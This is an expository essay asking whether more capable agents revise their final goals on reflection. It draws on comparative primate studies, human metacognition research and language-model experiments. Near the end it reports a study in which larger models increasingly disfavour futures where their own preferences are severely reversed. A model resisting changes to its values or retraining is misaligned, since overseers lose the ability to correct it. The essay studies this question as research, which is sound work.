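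Only primates currently have a usable scale of general capability, and it is coarse, with the great apes at the top and lemurs near the bottom. Absolute brain volume is a passable proxy for general capability among monkeys and apes, but not when comparing primates with birds. The general factor within a species can't rank species, but researchers could use it to test whether more capable chimpanzees revise their goals more than others do.

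Crows and parrots would each need their own capability scale. Researchers could then test separately in primates, crows and parrots whether goal revision increases with capability. If it did in all three groups, that would be evidence of convergence, and researchers would not need to rank species from different groups, such as ravens and gorillas, against each other.

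## Shared ancestry and uneven testing

Researchers test apes, crows and parrots as separate groups, rather than counting each species individually, because related species can share a trait inherited from a common ancestor. This problem is called phylogenetic non-independence. For example, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all lack tails because their common ancestor had none, so they count as one case of taillessness rather than three.

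Felsenstein (1985) pointed out in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that most standard statistical tests assume independent data points. Because species share ancestors, their data are not independent, and the tests make results look more significant than they are.

Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, describe Felsenstein's best-known illustration, which plots two traits for 40 species. The species belong to two groups of 20 that diverged long ago, and the species within each group split from one another recently. The two traits are uncorrelated within each group. They seem to rise together across all 40 species only because the two groups' ancestors differed.

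Many physiologists were hostile to this way of thinking, and one told Huey that he and his allies were "killing comparative physiology". Felsenstein's solution was also hard to use because it needs a detailed family tree, and few existed in 1985.

### Comparing changes instead of species

His solution, called independent contrasts, compares evolutionary changes rather than species. Take two sister species, meaning each other's closest relatives in the sample. Any difference between them has arisen since they split, so it owes nothing to the history they share with the rest of the tree. The contrast between them is

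contrast = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two species' values for some trait, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the lengths of their branches, usually in millions of years. Species that split long ago have had more time to diverge, so a given difference between them is less surprising. The formula assumes Brownian motion, in which a trait changes at random in small steps and the typical difference grows with the square root of time.

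Suppose two sister species score 62 and 50 for general capability and split 8 million years ago. Their contrast is 12 / √16 = 3. If they had split only 2 million years ago, it would be 12 / √4 = 6.

LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains how to work through a whole tree:

1. Calculate the contrast for one pair of sister species.
2. Replace the pair with their common ancestor, and give it a weighted average of their values. In the example with 8 million years, this is 56.
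3. Lengthen the ancestor's branch by *v*₁*v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂), which is 4 million years in the example, because the average is only an estimate.
4. Repeat until no pairs remain.

A tree of *n* species gives *n* − 1 contrasts, so 49 mammals give 48. To test the comparative argument, a researcher would calculate contrasts for capability and for goal revision, then check whether big increases in one tend to come with big increases in the other.

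Phylogenetic regression, which has largely replaced this method, fits a line through all the species on one graph. Ordinary regression treats each species' distance from the line as independent, but phylogenetic regression accounts for the fact that close relatives tend to fall on the same side of it. Ten closely related monkey species therefore count for much less than ten distantly related animals. The method can also include other possible causes, such as diet, alongside capability.

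Many versions of the method estimate from the data how much ancestry matters, using a number called λ (lambda) that usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a family tree goes back 25 million years and two of its species had the same ancestors for the first 20 million. The expected correlation between their distances from the line is 0.8 if λ is 1, 0.4 if λ is 0.5, and 0 if λ is 0, as if the two species were unrelated.

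### Twelve primates and one comparison

Nobody has scored a large set of species for goal revision, so these methods can't be applied to it yet. The nearest substitute is a table in which Subias and colleagues rate 12 primate species on metacognition, based on tests of an animal's knowledge of its own uncertainty, not its goals. "High" means success in several kinds of test with proper controls, "moderate" means mixed results or only one kind of test, and "low" means few or no positive results.

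| Species | Kinds of test | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee | Looking for information, acting on confidence | High |
| Orangutan | Looking for information, opting out | High |
| Gorilla | Looking for information, opting out | High |
| Bonobo | Looking for information | Moderate |
| Rhesus macaque | Looking for information, opting out, betting | High |
| Lion-tailed macaque | Looking for information | Moderate |
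| Japanese macaque | Looking for information | Moderate |
| Guinea baboon | Looking for information | Moderate |
| Tufted capuchin | Looking for information, opting out, acting on confidence | Moderate |
| Red-bellied lemur | Looking for information | Low |
| Ring-tailed lemur | Looking for information | Low |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | Looking for information | Low |

All nine monkey and ape species rate moderate or high, and all three lemur species rate low. There are 220 ways to pick three species out of 12, so if the species were independent, the chance that the three low ratings would fall on the three lemurs would be 1 in 220, or about 0.0045. Most journals would treat that as strong evidence of a difference between the groups.

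Accounting for shared ancestry removes nearly all of this evidence. The ancestors of lemurs split from the ancestors of monkeys and apes once, and a single change at that point, whether a gain on one side or a loss on the other, would explain the difference between the two groups. The table's twelve comparisons therefore count as one, and a single comparison has an even chance of favouring the more capable side by luck.

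That one comparison also depends on one experiment, because all the lemur results come from a study by Taylor and colleagues that used only the tubes task. Subias and colleagues point out that the lemurs may not have paid attention when the experimenter hid the food, or may not have understood that they could see through a transparent tube. Looking may also have been so easy that they had no reason to be selective about it.

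Three of the four great apes rate "high" but only one of the five monkeys does, a difference that may reflect uneven testing rather than a gradual increase from monkeys to great apes. A species that has taken only one kind of test can't rate high, and that rule alone keeps bonobos, baboons and two of the macaques at "moderate". Capuchins are the only species rated moderate that have taken several kinds of test, and their results were mixed.

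### Why corrections fail when one event drives the pattern

Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) show in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* that phylogenetic regression often fails to give a split like the one between lemurs and other primates its proper weight. They simulated two groups of species with two traits that evolved independently. On the branch leading to one group, they made both traits jump suddenly, each by an independent random amount.

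The jump produced one very large contrast among many small ones, and this single point pulled the regression line towards it. The bigger the jump, the more often the analysis reported a significant link between traits that had none. Estimating λ did not solve the problem. Methods based on Brownian motion assume that traits change in small steps, so they give a single large change too much weight.

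Traits that are either present or absent can mislead in a similar way. Milk and middle ear bones occur together in mammals and nowhere else, and both appeared on the branch leading to mammals. The link between them would be highly significant under a widely used test, although Darwin warned against this sort of inference.

Uyeda and colleagues work out why. Let *t* be the length of the branch on which both traits appeared, and *T* the total length of all the branches in the tree. If the traits are unconnected, both have to land on that branch by chance, which has a probability of (*t*/*T*)². If one trait always brings the other with it, only one has to land there, which has a probability of *t*/*T*. The explanation that links them therefore does better by a factor of

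(*t*/*T*) / (*t*/*T*)² = *T*/*t*

If the branch makes up 1% of the tree, the factor is 100. Adding enough reptiles and fish to double the tree's size raises the factor to 200, even though the new species include no further cases of milk or middle ear bones.

The comparative argument has much the same problem if only humans revise their goals on reflection. That ability and our exceptional capability would then both have appeared on the branch that separates us from chimpanzees. Adding fifty species of monkey would make the statistics look more impressive, but it wouldn't supply a second case of the two appearing together, or separate capability from language, which appeared on the same branch.

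Huey and colleagues describe a similar problem in a semi-hypothetical study of how diving affects the heart. A physiologist compares a muskrat, which dives, with a guinea pig, which doesn't. But the muskrat is also wild and lives at low altitude, the guinea pig is domesticated and comes from high altitude, and the two have evolved separately for tens of millions of years. Any of these differences could explain what the physiologist finds.

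Uyeda and colleagues think such coincidences have some value as evidence. It is surprising for two traits to appear on the same short branch and never come or go anywhere else, provided that the researcher chose them without knowing where they occur. In practice, people often choose traits because they already know the traits occur together. The comparative argument probably has this flaw, since it starts from two traits that humans have noticed in themselves.

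They propose testing a hypothesis against a rival model that includes a one-off evolutionary jump. They tried this on data from 22 lizard species, whose muscles seemed to have evolved to suit how each species escapes predators. Much of the evidence came from horned lizards, an unusual group that can squirt blood from their eye sockets. Allowing for a single jump in horned lizards weakened the hypothesis, but escape behaviour still explained much of the remaining variation. If humans are the only species known to revise their goals on reflection, allowing for a jump on the human branch leaves no variation to explain.

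### Different tests for different species

Researchers also rarely give different species the same test, and a family tree can't correct for that. Apes have mostly taken some version of the tubes task, with little training and few trials, while macaques have mostly taken opt-out tests on a computer, often after long training.

Small differences in method can be mistaken for differences between minds. An animal that has found every tube but one empty could infer that the food is in the last one. Apes sometimes make this inference, while macaques have shown no clear sign of it. But the macaques had three or four tubes, and gorillas also failed when they had four.

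Training may also explain why macaques seem more consistent than apes. Most macaques show the expected pattern, but three of the six chimpanzees in Call and Carpenter's original tubes study looked far more than they needed to. An ape with thousands of practice trials might look less often.

Some tests don't need long training. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rosati and Santos gave free-ranging rhesus macaques one trial each. Two tubes lay on the ground in a V shape. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to go straight to it, while those that hadn't tended to walk to the point from which they could look into both tubes. Researchers could give this test to many other species, but it doesn't rule out simpler explanations on its own.

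Differences in species' senses are harder to correct for. Lemurs rely heavily on smell and sound, so a visual test may underrate them. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett doubt that adjusting the equipment can fix this, because they think an animal's cognition can't be separated from its senses and body. They give the example of babies who fail the A-not-B task but can pass it if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms at the right moment or stands them up. In another of their examples, three primate species watched a magician's hand movements, and how well they predicted the outcome depended on how opposable their own thumbs were.

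These results make it hard to rank all animals by pure thinking power. They are less of a problem for asking whether an animal gives up a goal after receiving evidence against it, as long as the animal can perceive that evidence.

Small samples are another source of error. Cauchoix and Chaine cite an analysis in which individuals of the best-sampled species succeeded anywhere from 25% to 100% of the time on the same task. If scores were spread evenly over that range, the average scores of two groups of three animals from the same species would differ by 15 percentage points or more about 40% of the time. With 25 animals in each group, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

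Some failures may never be published. A team that finds nothing in chimpanzees might blame its apparatus and not report the result, while the same result in lemurs might seem worth publishing. The size of this bias in metacognition research is unclear, and journals have published failures by capuchins. But the bias could matter a great deal for popular laboratory species. Suppose 20 teams test a species that lacks an ability, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If that happens and the teams with negative results don't publish, every published result for the species will be positive.

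### Diet and social life as common causes

Even with fair tests and complete records, capability and goal revision might rise together because something else affects both. Comparative studies have linked brain size to diet and social group size, and Cauchoix and Chaine warn that such correlations can't establish a cause. If an unpredictable food supply correlated at 0.6 with capability and at 0.6 with goal revision, the two would correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) without either affecting the other.

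Subias and colleagues discuss several possible causes of metacognition. Changing food supplies and shifting social groups might favour it. Social tolerance, which some studies have linked to better impulse control, might also favour it, or fierce competition for food might, because an animal might benefit from predicting its rivals.

Comparing close relatives could help separate these ideas. If tolerance matters most, bonobos should do better than chimpanzees, and Tonkean macaques better than rhesus macaques. If competition matters most, the reverse should be true. The members of each pair belong to the same genus and probably differ little in general capability, so capability alone would predict only a small difference.

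### Why birds, octopuses and bees are the strongest test

Testing another macaque would add little evidence, because it shares nearly all its evolutionary history with macaques that researchers have already tested. Testing more distantly related animals would add much more. The last common ancestor of crows and apes, for example, lived over 300 million years ago. Barton and Barrett note that complex centralized brains evolved independently in three lineages: chordates (including all vertebrates), cephalopods (including octopuses and cuttlefish), and arthropods (including insects). If capability and goal revision rose together within each lineage, a single event in a common ancestor could not explain the pattern.

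Cephalopods are particularly useful because they separate traits that often occur together in clever vertebrates. They mostly live alone and die young, and their brain size doesn't correlate with sociality or life history. If the more capable cephalopods revised their goals more, group living and a long childhood would be poor explanations for the difference. If capable apes and crows revised their goals more but capable octopuses did not, social life would look like a better explanation than capability.

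Similar behaviour may still come from different processes. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm continues to explore its surroundings in complex ways. Barton and Barrett therefore warn against assuming that an octopus and an ape solve a problem in the same way. These differences could help in testing for a general law, because a link between capability and goal revision that held in both animals would be less likely to depend on some peculiarity of vertebrate brains. But the test would have to distinguish reflection from simpler changes of goal in both animals.

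### A study that could detect a law

One way to look for a law is to compare pairs of close relatives, an idea that Felsenstein traces to a 1942 book by the botanist Salisbury. The two species in each pair should differ in capability, and the lines connecting them on the family tree should not overlap with those of any other pair, so that each pair is a separate comparison. Felsenstein objected that this approach discards at least half the data, but it is easy to interpret.

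If capability makes no difference, the more capable species should revise its goals more in about half the pairs. With 20 pairs, 15 or more would point in the same direction by chance only about 4% of the time. If the more capable species actually revises its goals more in 80% of such pairs, a study of 20 pairs would have about an 80% chance of detecting the link, and a study of 12 pairs would have about a 56% chance.

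An adequate study might go like this:

1. Choose five pairs each from primates, birds, cephalopods and insects. Match the two species in a pair for diet and social life as closely as possible.
2. Work out which species in each pair is more capable, using a wide range of problems that leave out self-control and reflection. Do this before anyone tests goal revision.
3. Use one common protocol for goal revision, such as the experiment with the mango and the trough. Keep the training, number of trials and scoring the same for every species, and change only the foods and signals to suit the animals' senses.
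4. Test about 25 animals from each species.
5. Publish the plan in advance and all the results afterwards, including failures.
6. Compare the proposed law with a model in which a few lineages changed for unrelated reasons. Repeat the analysis without each of the four groups in turn.

This design partly answers Barton and Barrett because it compares octopuses only with other cephalopods, so researchers don't have to decide whether a test is equally fair to an octopus and an ape. It would need 40 species and 1,000 animals, nearly twice as many animals as in the 2014 comparison of self-control.

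Designing the common protocol would probably be harder than finding the animals. In the mango experiment, an ape learns what made it ill by watching its companions. This may not work for an animal that lives alone, which might need other evidence, such as a smell it already associates with bad water. Researchers would also have to build capability scales for cephalopods and insects from scratch.

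If the more capable species were better at revising its own goals in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, including a majority in each of the four groups, that would be good evidence of a law. If this held for all five primate pairs but the other groups showed no pattern, the explanation would more likely be something about primates. Humans and chimpanzees could be one of the primate pairs, but they would count for no more than any other pair.

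## Evidence from humans, the one species known to revise its goals on reflection

Humans are the clearest case of reflective goal revision in the comparative argument, so the argument depends heavily on what causes it in us. General capability may be the cause, but people also have language, live under shared norms and inherit many conflicting drives, and any of these might matter more.

| Possible cause | How it might lead someone to revise a goal | What it predicts for a very capable agent |
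| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability | She reasons well enough to notice faults in her goals as well as her plans | It revises its goals even without language, norms or conflicting drives |
| Language | She can put a desire into words and question it, and so can her friends | It revises its goals only if it can describe them |
| Shared norms | Other people expect her to justify what she wants | It keeps its goals if it answers to nobody |
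| Conflicting drives | One thing she wants gives her a reason against another | It keeps its goal if it has only one |

Korsgaard gives norms a central place, as does Tomasello's account of human agency in *The Evolution of Agency*. Conflicting drives have one advantage as an explanation of goal revision, because they give a person more than one standard for judging a goal, whereas a paperclip maximiser has only one. A woman who wants both to be admired at work and to be close to her children can see how her ambition hurts her children and come to think it isn't worth having.

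Conflicting desires can't be enough by themselves to make an animal revise its goals. A grazing deer that smells a wolf has conflicting drives, and it simply acts on the stronger one. People may also need language or norms before a conflict between two desires leads them to object to one of them.

Humans differ from chimpanzees in capability, language and norms all at once, so comparing humans with each other may be more helpful. Nearly all adults have language, norms and conflicting drives, but they differ in intelligence. If general capability makes people revise their goals, more intelligent people should do so more often than less intelligent people with similar lives.

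This test is limited because people differ much less from one another in capability than they do from chimpanzees. Capability could matter a great deal up to some threshold that nearly every adult has passed, in which case intelligence and goal revision would be unrelated among adults. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because people who do well on intelligence tests tend to be good with words. Still, the comparative argument depends on the link between capability and goal revision continuing beyond the human level. If the link had already levelled off among humans, it would be a poor basis for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

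### Intelligence and self-monitoring

Most of the relevant research concerns metacognition, which is at best a precondition for revising goals. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Ohtani and Hisasaka that found a very weak correlation, 0.13, between intelligence and questionnaire measures of metacognition. With a correlation that weak, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also have the higher metacognition score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if intelligence and metacognition scores were unrelated.

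Other measures of metacognition sometimes give a higher correlation with intelligence. *Metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive strategies of gifted and average children* describes a "mixed model", in which intelligence and metacognition overlap somewhat and their correlation is low or medium. PsyPost's *Higher intelligence might accelerate the development of metacognitive knowledge in mathematics* reports that more intelligent pupils tended to gain more knowledge about thinking over time. A pupil who has learned when to check a calculation is better equipped to solve equations, but her reasons for solving them may not have changed.

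A more basic problem with questionnaires is that people need good self-knowledge to report accurately how much of it they have. In Double's main study, 179 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and solved 12 puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning. They rated their confidence in each dot judgement, and 87 also rated their confidence in their puzzle answers. About four weeks later, they all rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I'm realistic about my capabilities".

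People who described themselves as better at monitoring their own thinking solved fewer puzzles (*r* = −0.23). Their confidence was also a worse guide to which puzzles they had got right (*r* = −0.23), and they were more confident in their answers about the dots (*r* = 0.30). People who overrate their answers may well overrate their self-awareness too, and those who notice their mistakes may rate themselves low.

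Double's result may not apply to every questionnaire. An earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies found a small positive correlation (0.22) between questionnaire scores and measures taken during a task. The two methods also measure different things. A person might monitor herself carefully in her job, and report this on a questionnaire, but pay little attention to how well she is counting dots.

### Separating self-monitoring from skill

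Measures based on confidence ratings tend to make people who are good at a task look good at monitoring themselves on it. *How to measure metacognition* therefore distinguishes between metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and metacognitive efficiency, which is that sensitivity relative to the person's skill at the task.

Efficiency is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. *d*′ measures how well someone tells the two possible answers apart, and meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that would produce her confidence ratings if she had ideal insight into her own performance. Suppose one person has a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.6, and another has a *d*′ of 1 and a meta-*d*′ of 0.8. The first person's confidence is a better guide to her answers because she is better at the task, but both have an efficiency of 0.8.

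*Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* (Palmer, David and Fleming, 2014) compared this ratio with IQ. In the visual task, people saw two brief displays of striped patches and had to say which display had a patch that stood out from the others. That patch became harder to spot after two correct answers and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone at about 70% correct. A second task tested memory for words. Double's data can be used to make a similar comparison between scores on the reasoning puzzles and efficiency in judging dots.

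| Measure of ability | Measure of self-monitoring | People | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQ (Palmer and colleagues) | Efficiency in the visual task | 33 | 0.12 |
| IQ (Palmer and colleagues) | Efficiency in the memory task | 27 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning puzzles (Double) | Efficiency in judging dots | 179 | −0.02 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. The two from Palmer and colleagues are weak evidence either way, because a sample of 33 people is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.44. Double's larger sample narrows the range to roughly −0.17 to 0.13. A strong link between reasoning ability and this kind of self-monitoring therefore looks unlikely, though a weak one remains possible.

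Good learners may be slightly worse at predicting what they will remember. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, pooled 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied material such as word pairs, judged how likely they were to remember each item, and then took a recall test. People who recalled more were slightly less accurate about which items they would recall (*r* = −0.10), and they remembered many items they had expected to forget.

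Hu and colleagues were right to leave out multiple-choice tests, because a learner who correctly predicts that she won't remember a word may still pick it by luck, making her prediction look wrong. This would happen more to weak learners, who guess more often. But the study measured learning ability by recall on the same task, so it doesn't show that intelligent people in general know themselves less well.

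Self-monitoring seems to be a fairly general trait, distinct from task performance. In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, people's ability to judge their own answers was unrelated to how well they did on a memory task (*r* = −0.03) or a reversal-learning task (*r* = 0.06), but people who judged their answers accurately on one task tended to do so on the other (*r* = 0.37). In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, metacognitive efficiency similarly correlated in five of six pairs of tasks, including some pairs in which performance did not.

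This is discouraging for the comparative argument. If monitoring one's own mind came with general capability, the link should be easy to see in humans, whose test scores differ so much. But these studies don't settle whether capability brings the ability to revise one's goals, because a person could be excellent at judging her memory for words and never ask what she is living for, or the reverse.

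### Learning to examine oneself

If intelligence explains little of the variation in self-monitoring, mood may explain some of the rest. Rouault, Seow and colleagues (2018), in *Psychiatric Symptom Dimensions Are Associated With Dissociable Shifts in Metacognition*, tested 995 people online in two experiments. In the first, IQ was unrelated to how confident people were. In the second, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but just as accurate. Rouault and colleagues didn't test goals, but if the finding extends to them, a depressed person might doubt her ambitions more than a cheerful one without having found better reasons against them.

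Culture is another possible explanation, closer to the one based on norms. *Knowing Ourselves Together* proposes that people learn metacognitive skill from others. If so, those who are good at imitating others and working out what others think should also be better at judging their own performance, and a brilliant agent that had grown up alone might be poor at it. Tomasello suggests nearly the opposite order for great apes. He thinks they first monitored their own decisions and then attributed similar mental states to rivals.

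PsyPost's *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics* describes a study of adults which found that environment may affect metacognition more than genes do. This gives some support to learning over inheritance, but the effects were modest and the researchers wanted larger samples. "Environment" also covers far more than norms, including schooling, illness and chance, so the finding is consistent with the cultural explanation but also with others.

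### Giving up a goal that is out of reach

Psychologists have studied changes of goal directly, but mostly in people who have run into difficulty. They call giving up a goal "disengagement" and taking up a new one "reengagement". *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of this research, explains that Carsten Wrosch and colleagues treat these as separate processes, whereas some earlier work treated them as parts of a single way of coping. The distinction is useful because a runner with a ruined knee may give up marathons and start coaching, or may give them up without taking up a new goal.

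In a meta-analysis that the review describes, people who disengaged from goals more readily had fewer negative feelings and a higher quality of life. The same was true of people who took up new goals, who also had more positive feelings. The links were generally stronger for taking up new goals than for disengaging.

Neither response requires reflective goal revision. The runner stopped because she couldn't run, and she may still think marathons are one of the best things a person can do. If a surgeon repaired her knee, she might be running again within a month. Someone who had decided that marathons were a vain way to spend her weekends would not run them even with a healthy knee.

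People also find it easier to drop a subgoal than a higher-level goal, unless the two are closely tied, according to the review. In one experiment, optimistic people with a strong sense of control gave up on unsolvable anagrams faster than others when they had another task to turn to. They had presumably never cared about the anagrams for their own sake, so they were changing means or priorities. People appear to hold on hardest to their final goals, which are the goals the comparative argument is about.

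The largest recent synthesis, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled 1,421 results from 235 studies of disengagement, reengagement and flexibility in pursuing goals. It links all three to wellbeing but rates the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because many of the studies surveyed people only once. From a single survey, researchers can't tell whether letting go of a goal makes people happier or happier people find it easier to let go.

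Even a firm correlation between intelligence and disengagement would be hard to interpret. A more intelligent person may realize sooner that a goal is hopeless and give it up, without being any more critical of what she ultimately wants. This would make intelligent people look more flexible. But they may also be able to achieve more of their goals, and so have fewer hopeless ones to give up, which would make them look less flexible.

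Studies that follow people's values over many years avoid the focus on failure but have other problems. A common measure of stability is whether people keep their positions relative to each other. If everyone in a sample came to rate wealth two points lower on a ten-point scale, this measure would still show perfect stability. Stable values also don't show that people never reflect, since someone may examine her values every year and keep them all.

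### Do smarter people change their goals more?

The studies of metacognition don't test whether more capable people are more likely to revise their goals. They measured how well people judged their answers and didn't examine whether anyone had given up a final goal. People sometimes say that there is such a link, and examples are easy to think of, such as the gifted student who reads a book of philosophy and leaves law school.

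The examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because people can change careers without changing their final goals. A chemist who wants to reduce suffering from disease might leave her laboratory for a vaccine charity, then the charity for a government job, because each time she thinks she can do more good. Her brother might work at the same bank for forty years but halfway through stop caring about status and begin to live for his friends. Of the two, only the brother has changed his final goal. Intelligent people often have more education and more options, so anyone who counted career changes might well conclude that they revise their goals more.

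It is still unclear whether reflection changed the brother. He may have considered status and found it hollow, or he may have made new friends, enjoyed their company and thought of the reasons later. His own account may not help much. Double cites an argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often lack insight into their own mental processes and infer their reasons from general theories about why people act. The belief that humans revise their goals on reflection rests largely on people's own accounts. These are probably not always wrong, but reflection may be a less common cause than they suggest.

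A direct test would follow people over time and record their reasons before they had a chance to tidy them up:

1. Measure each person's intelligence, education and verbal skill at the start.
2. Ask what she wants and why, and repeat the question until she names things she wants for their own sake.
3. Ask her again every few months, and have her note any doubts about these goals as they arise.
4. When she gives up a goal, find out whether she would take it up again if it were easy and cost her nothing. If she would, she has probably changed only her means or her priorities.
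5. Check whether her doubts came before the change or only after it.

If intelligence correlated with goal revision as weakly as it does with questionnaire measures of metacognition (0.13), such a study would need about 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. It would need many more if only a few percent of them gave up a final goal during the study.

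## Experiments on language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, differ far more in capability than people do, and researchers can ask them all the same question in the same words. They all have language, so having it can't explain why one model examines itself more than another.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including many people's reflections on their own thoughts and doubts, so a model can produce a convincing account of its doubts without any self-examination. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore ignores what models say about themselves and adapts the opt-out tests used with animals.

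### Passing a question to a teammate

In the first of Ackerman's two games, the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or hand it over:

1. The model answers a set of questions alone, which shows which ones it gets right.
2. In a new session, with no memory of those answers, it reads an invented record of an earlier round and can see how often its teammate was right.
3. It goes through the questions and either answers each one or delegates it.
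4. Its aim is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

Suppose half the questions are easy for the model and half are hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, while its teammate gets 50% of each kind right. Either would score 50% alone, but the team would score 70% if the model delegated exactly the hard questions.

Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest from August 2025, on science questions and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model might delegate a question just because it looks hard, which is the kind of public cue that Hampton worried about in monkeys, so Ackerman controlled statistically for the question's topic, length and other visible features. Many models were still more likely to answer questions they had got right before. But the highest correlation was only 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all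 four question sets. More capable and more recent models tended to do better, and this trend was significant on three of the four sets.

Whether a model answered correctly is a rough measure of its confidence, since it may have guessed. For some models, Ackerman could use token probabilities instead. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a model gives every possible next token a probability. A model that gives option B a probability of 97% is in a sense surer than one that spreads its probability over all four options. This measure predicted the decision to delegate better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. The model can't look up these probabilities while it is choosing, but it may have access to the internal signal that produces them.

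Most models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Several delegated questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too few questions, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. That may explain its mediocre score, much as a tolerance for risk may explain why capuchins rarely opted out. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

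### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it probably said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier answer had merely been lost in transmission. The score is

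(changes when told "wrong" − changes when told "lost") / (100% − changes when told "lost")

A model that changed 60% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second would score 40 / 80, or 0.5, which is about what the best models scored.

A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman could check for these strategies only in models with usable token probabilities. Among those, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of the three strategies could explain. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and some stronger models from other companies did not pass. Ackerman suspects that success depends partly on post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned to predict text. Newer models differ from older ones in both post-training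 and capability, so either could explain the general improvement over time.

### Two ways to predict one's own mistakes

Developers can also train self-monitoring directly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to be right. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on new topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from what the models wrote and the second from a component added to read their internal states.

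The models had learned two different things. On questions similar to the training questions, their confidence followed their accuracy. On less similar questions, it followed their consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option over the others:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the options. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of about 0.88, but only a 1% chance of being right. If it monitors its consistency, it will be very confident in its wrong answer.

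Yax and colleagues compare the use of consistency to first-person knowledge, because it relies on information about the model's own state. Predicting accuracy on familiar topics is more like third-person knowledge, since an observer who had seen the model's past results could do the same. Only the use of consistency carried over to distant subjects.

As a model becomes more capable, the answers it strongly favours are more often right, so its consistency becomes a better guide to its accuracy. It would then appear to have more insight into when it is right, even if it monitored itself exactly as before. This complicates any claim that self-monitoring improves with capability.

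If models similarly examined their goals by checking how firmly and consistently they held them, they would approve a bad goal that they held without hesitation. Nobody has shown that models do this.

### Does self-monitoring rise with capability?

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), the broadest review of this research, reports that larger models generally do better on several measures of metacognition. In one of the clearest improvements, GPT-5 could describe how much weight it had given to different factors in its decisions, and could do so about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not.

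Some results point the other way. In one study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the smallest model in some families was best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though the study used only tasks with digits. In another, reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Models with similar test scores can also differ widely in metacognitive efficiency, the measure used in studies of people to separate self-monitoring from skill.

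Liu and colleagues warn that the link with size rests on few data points. The models were either very small or commercial ones whose size is secret, and different teams gave them different tasks. The rating scale can also affect the result. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of their ratings fell on three values. They appeared better at monitoring themselves when the scale ran from 0 to 20.

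A weak upward trend seems likely, with a lot of variation that capability doesn't explain. The human studies also found little connection between ability and self-monitoring, although the models cover a much wider range of ability than people do.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A language model can appear to change its mind about what it is doing in at least four ways:

- It revises an answer. In the Second Chance Game, a model picks option C instead of B, but it is still trying to answer correctly.
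- It drifts. Over a long task, its behaviour moves away from the goal it was given, without any decision to abandon that goal.
- Its developers retrain it, and it comes out with different preferences.
- It revises a final goal on reflection, which is the only one of these changes that would support the comparative argument.

Researchers have plenty of evidence for the other three, and much of it is about whether more capable models change less.

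### Larger models and firmer preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Preferences became more consistent as models scored higher on a broad exam of academic knowledge.

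The study also measured how models value futures in which their own preferences are reversed. Suppose a model values outcome A at 8 and outcome B at 2. A future in which it prefers B would be a severe reversal, while reversing its preference between two outcomes it values at 5 and 4 would be a mild one. Mazeika and colleagues added descriptions of such futures to the list of outcomes and had the models choose again. The larger the model, the more it tended to prefer mild reversals to severe ones.

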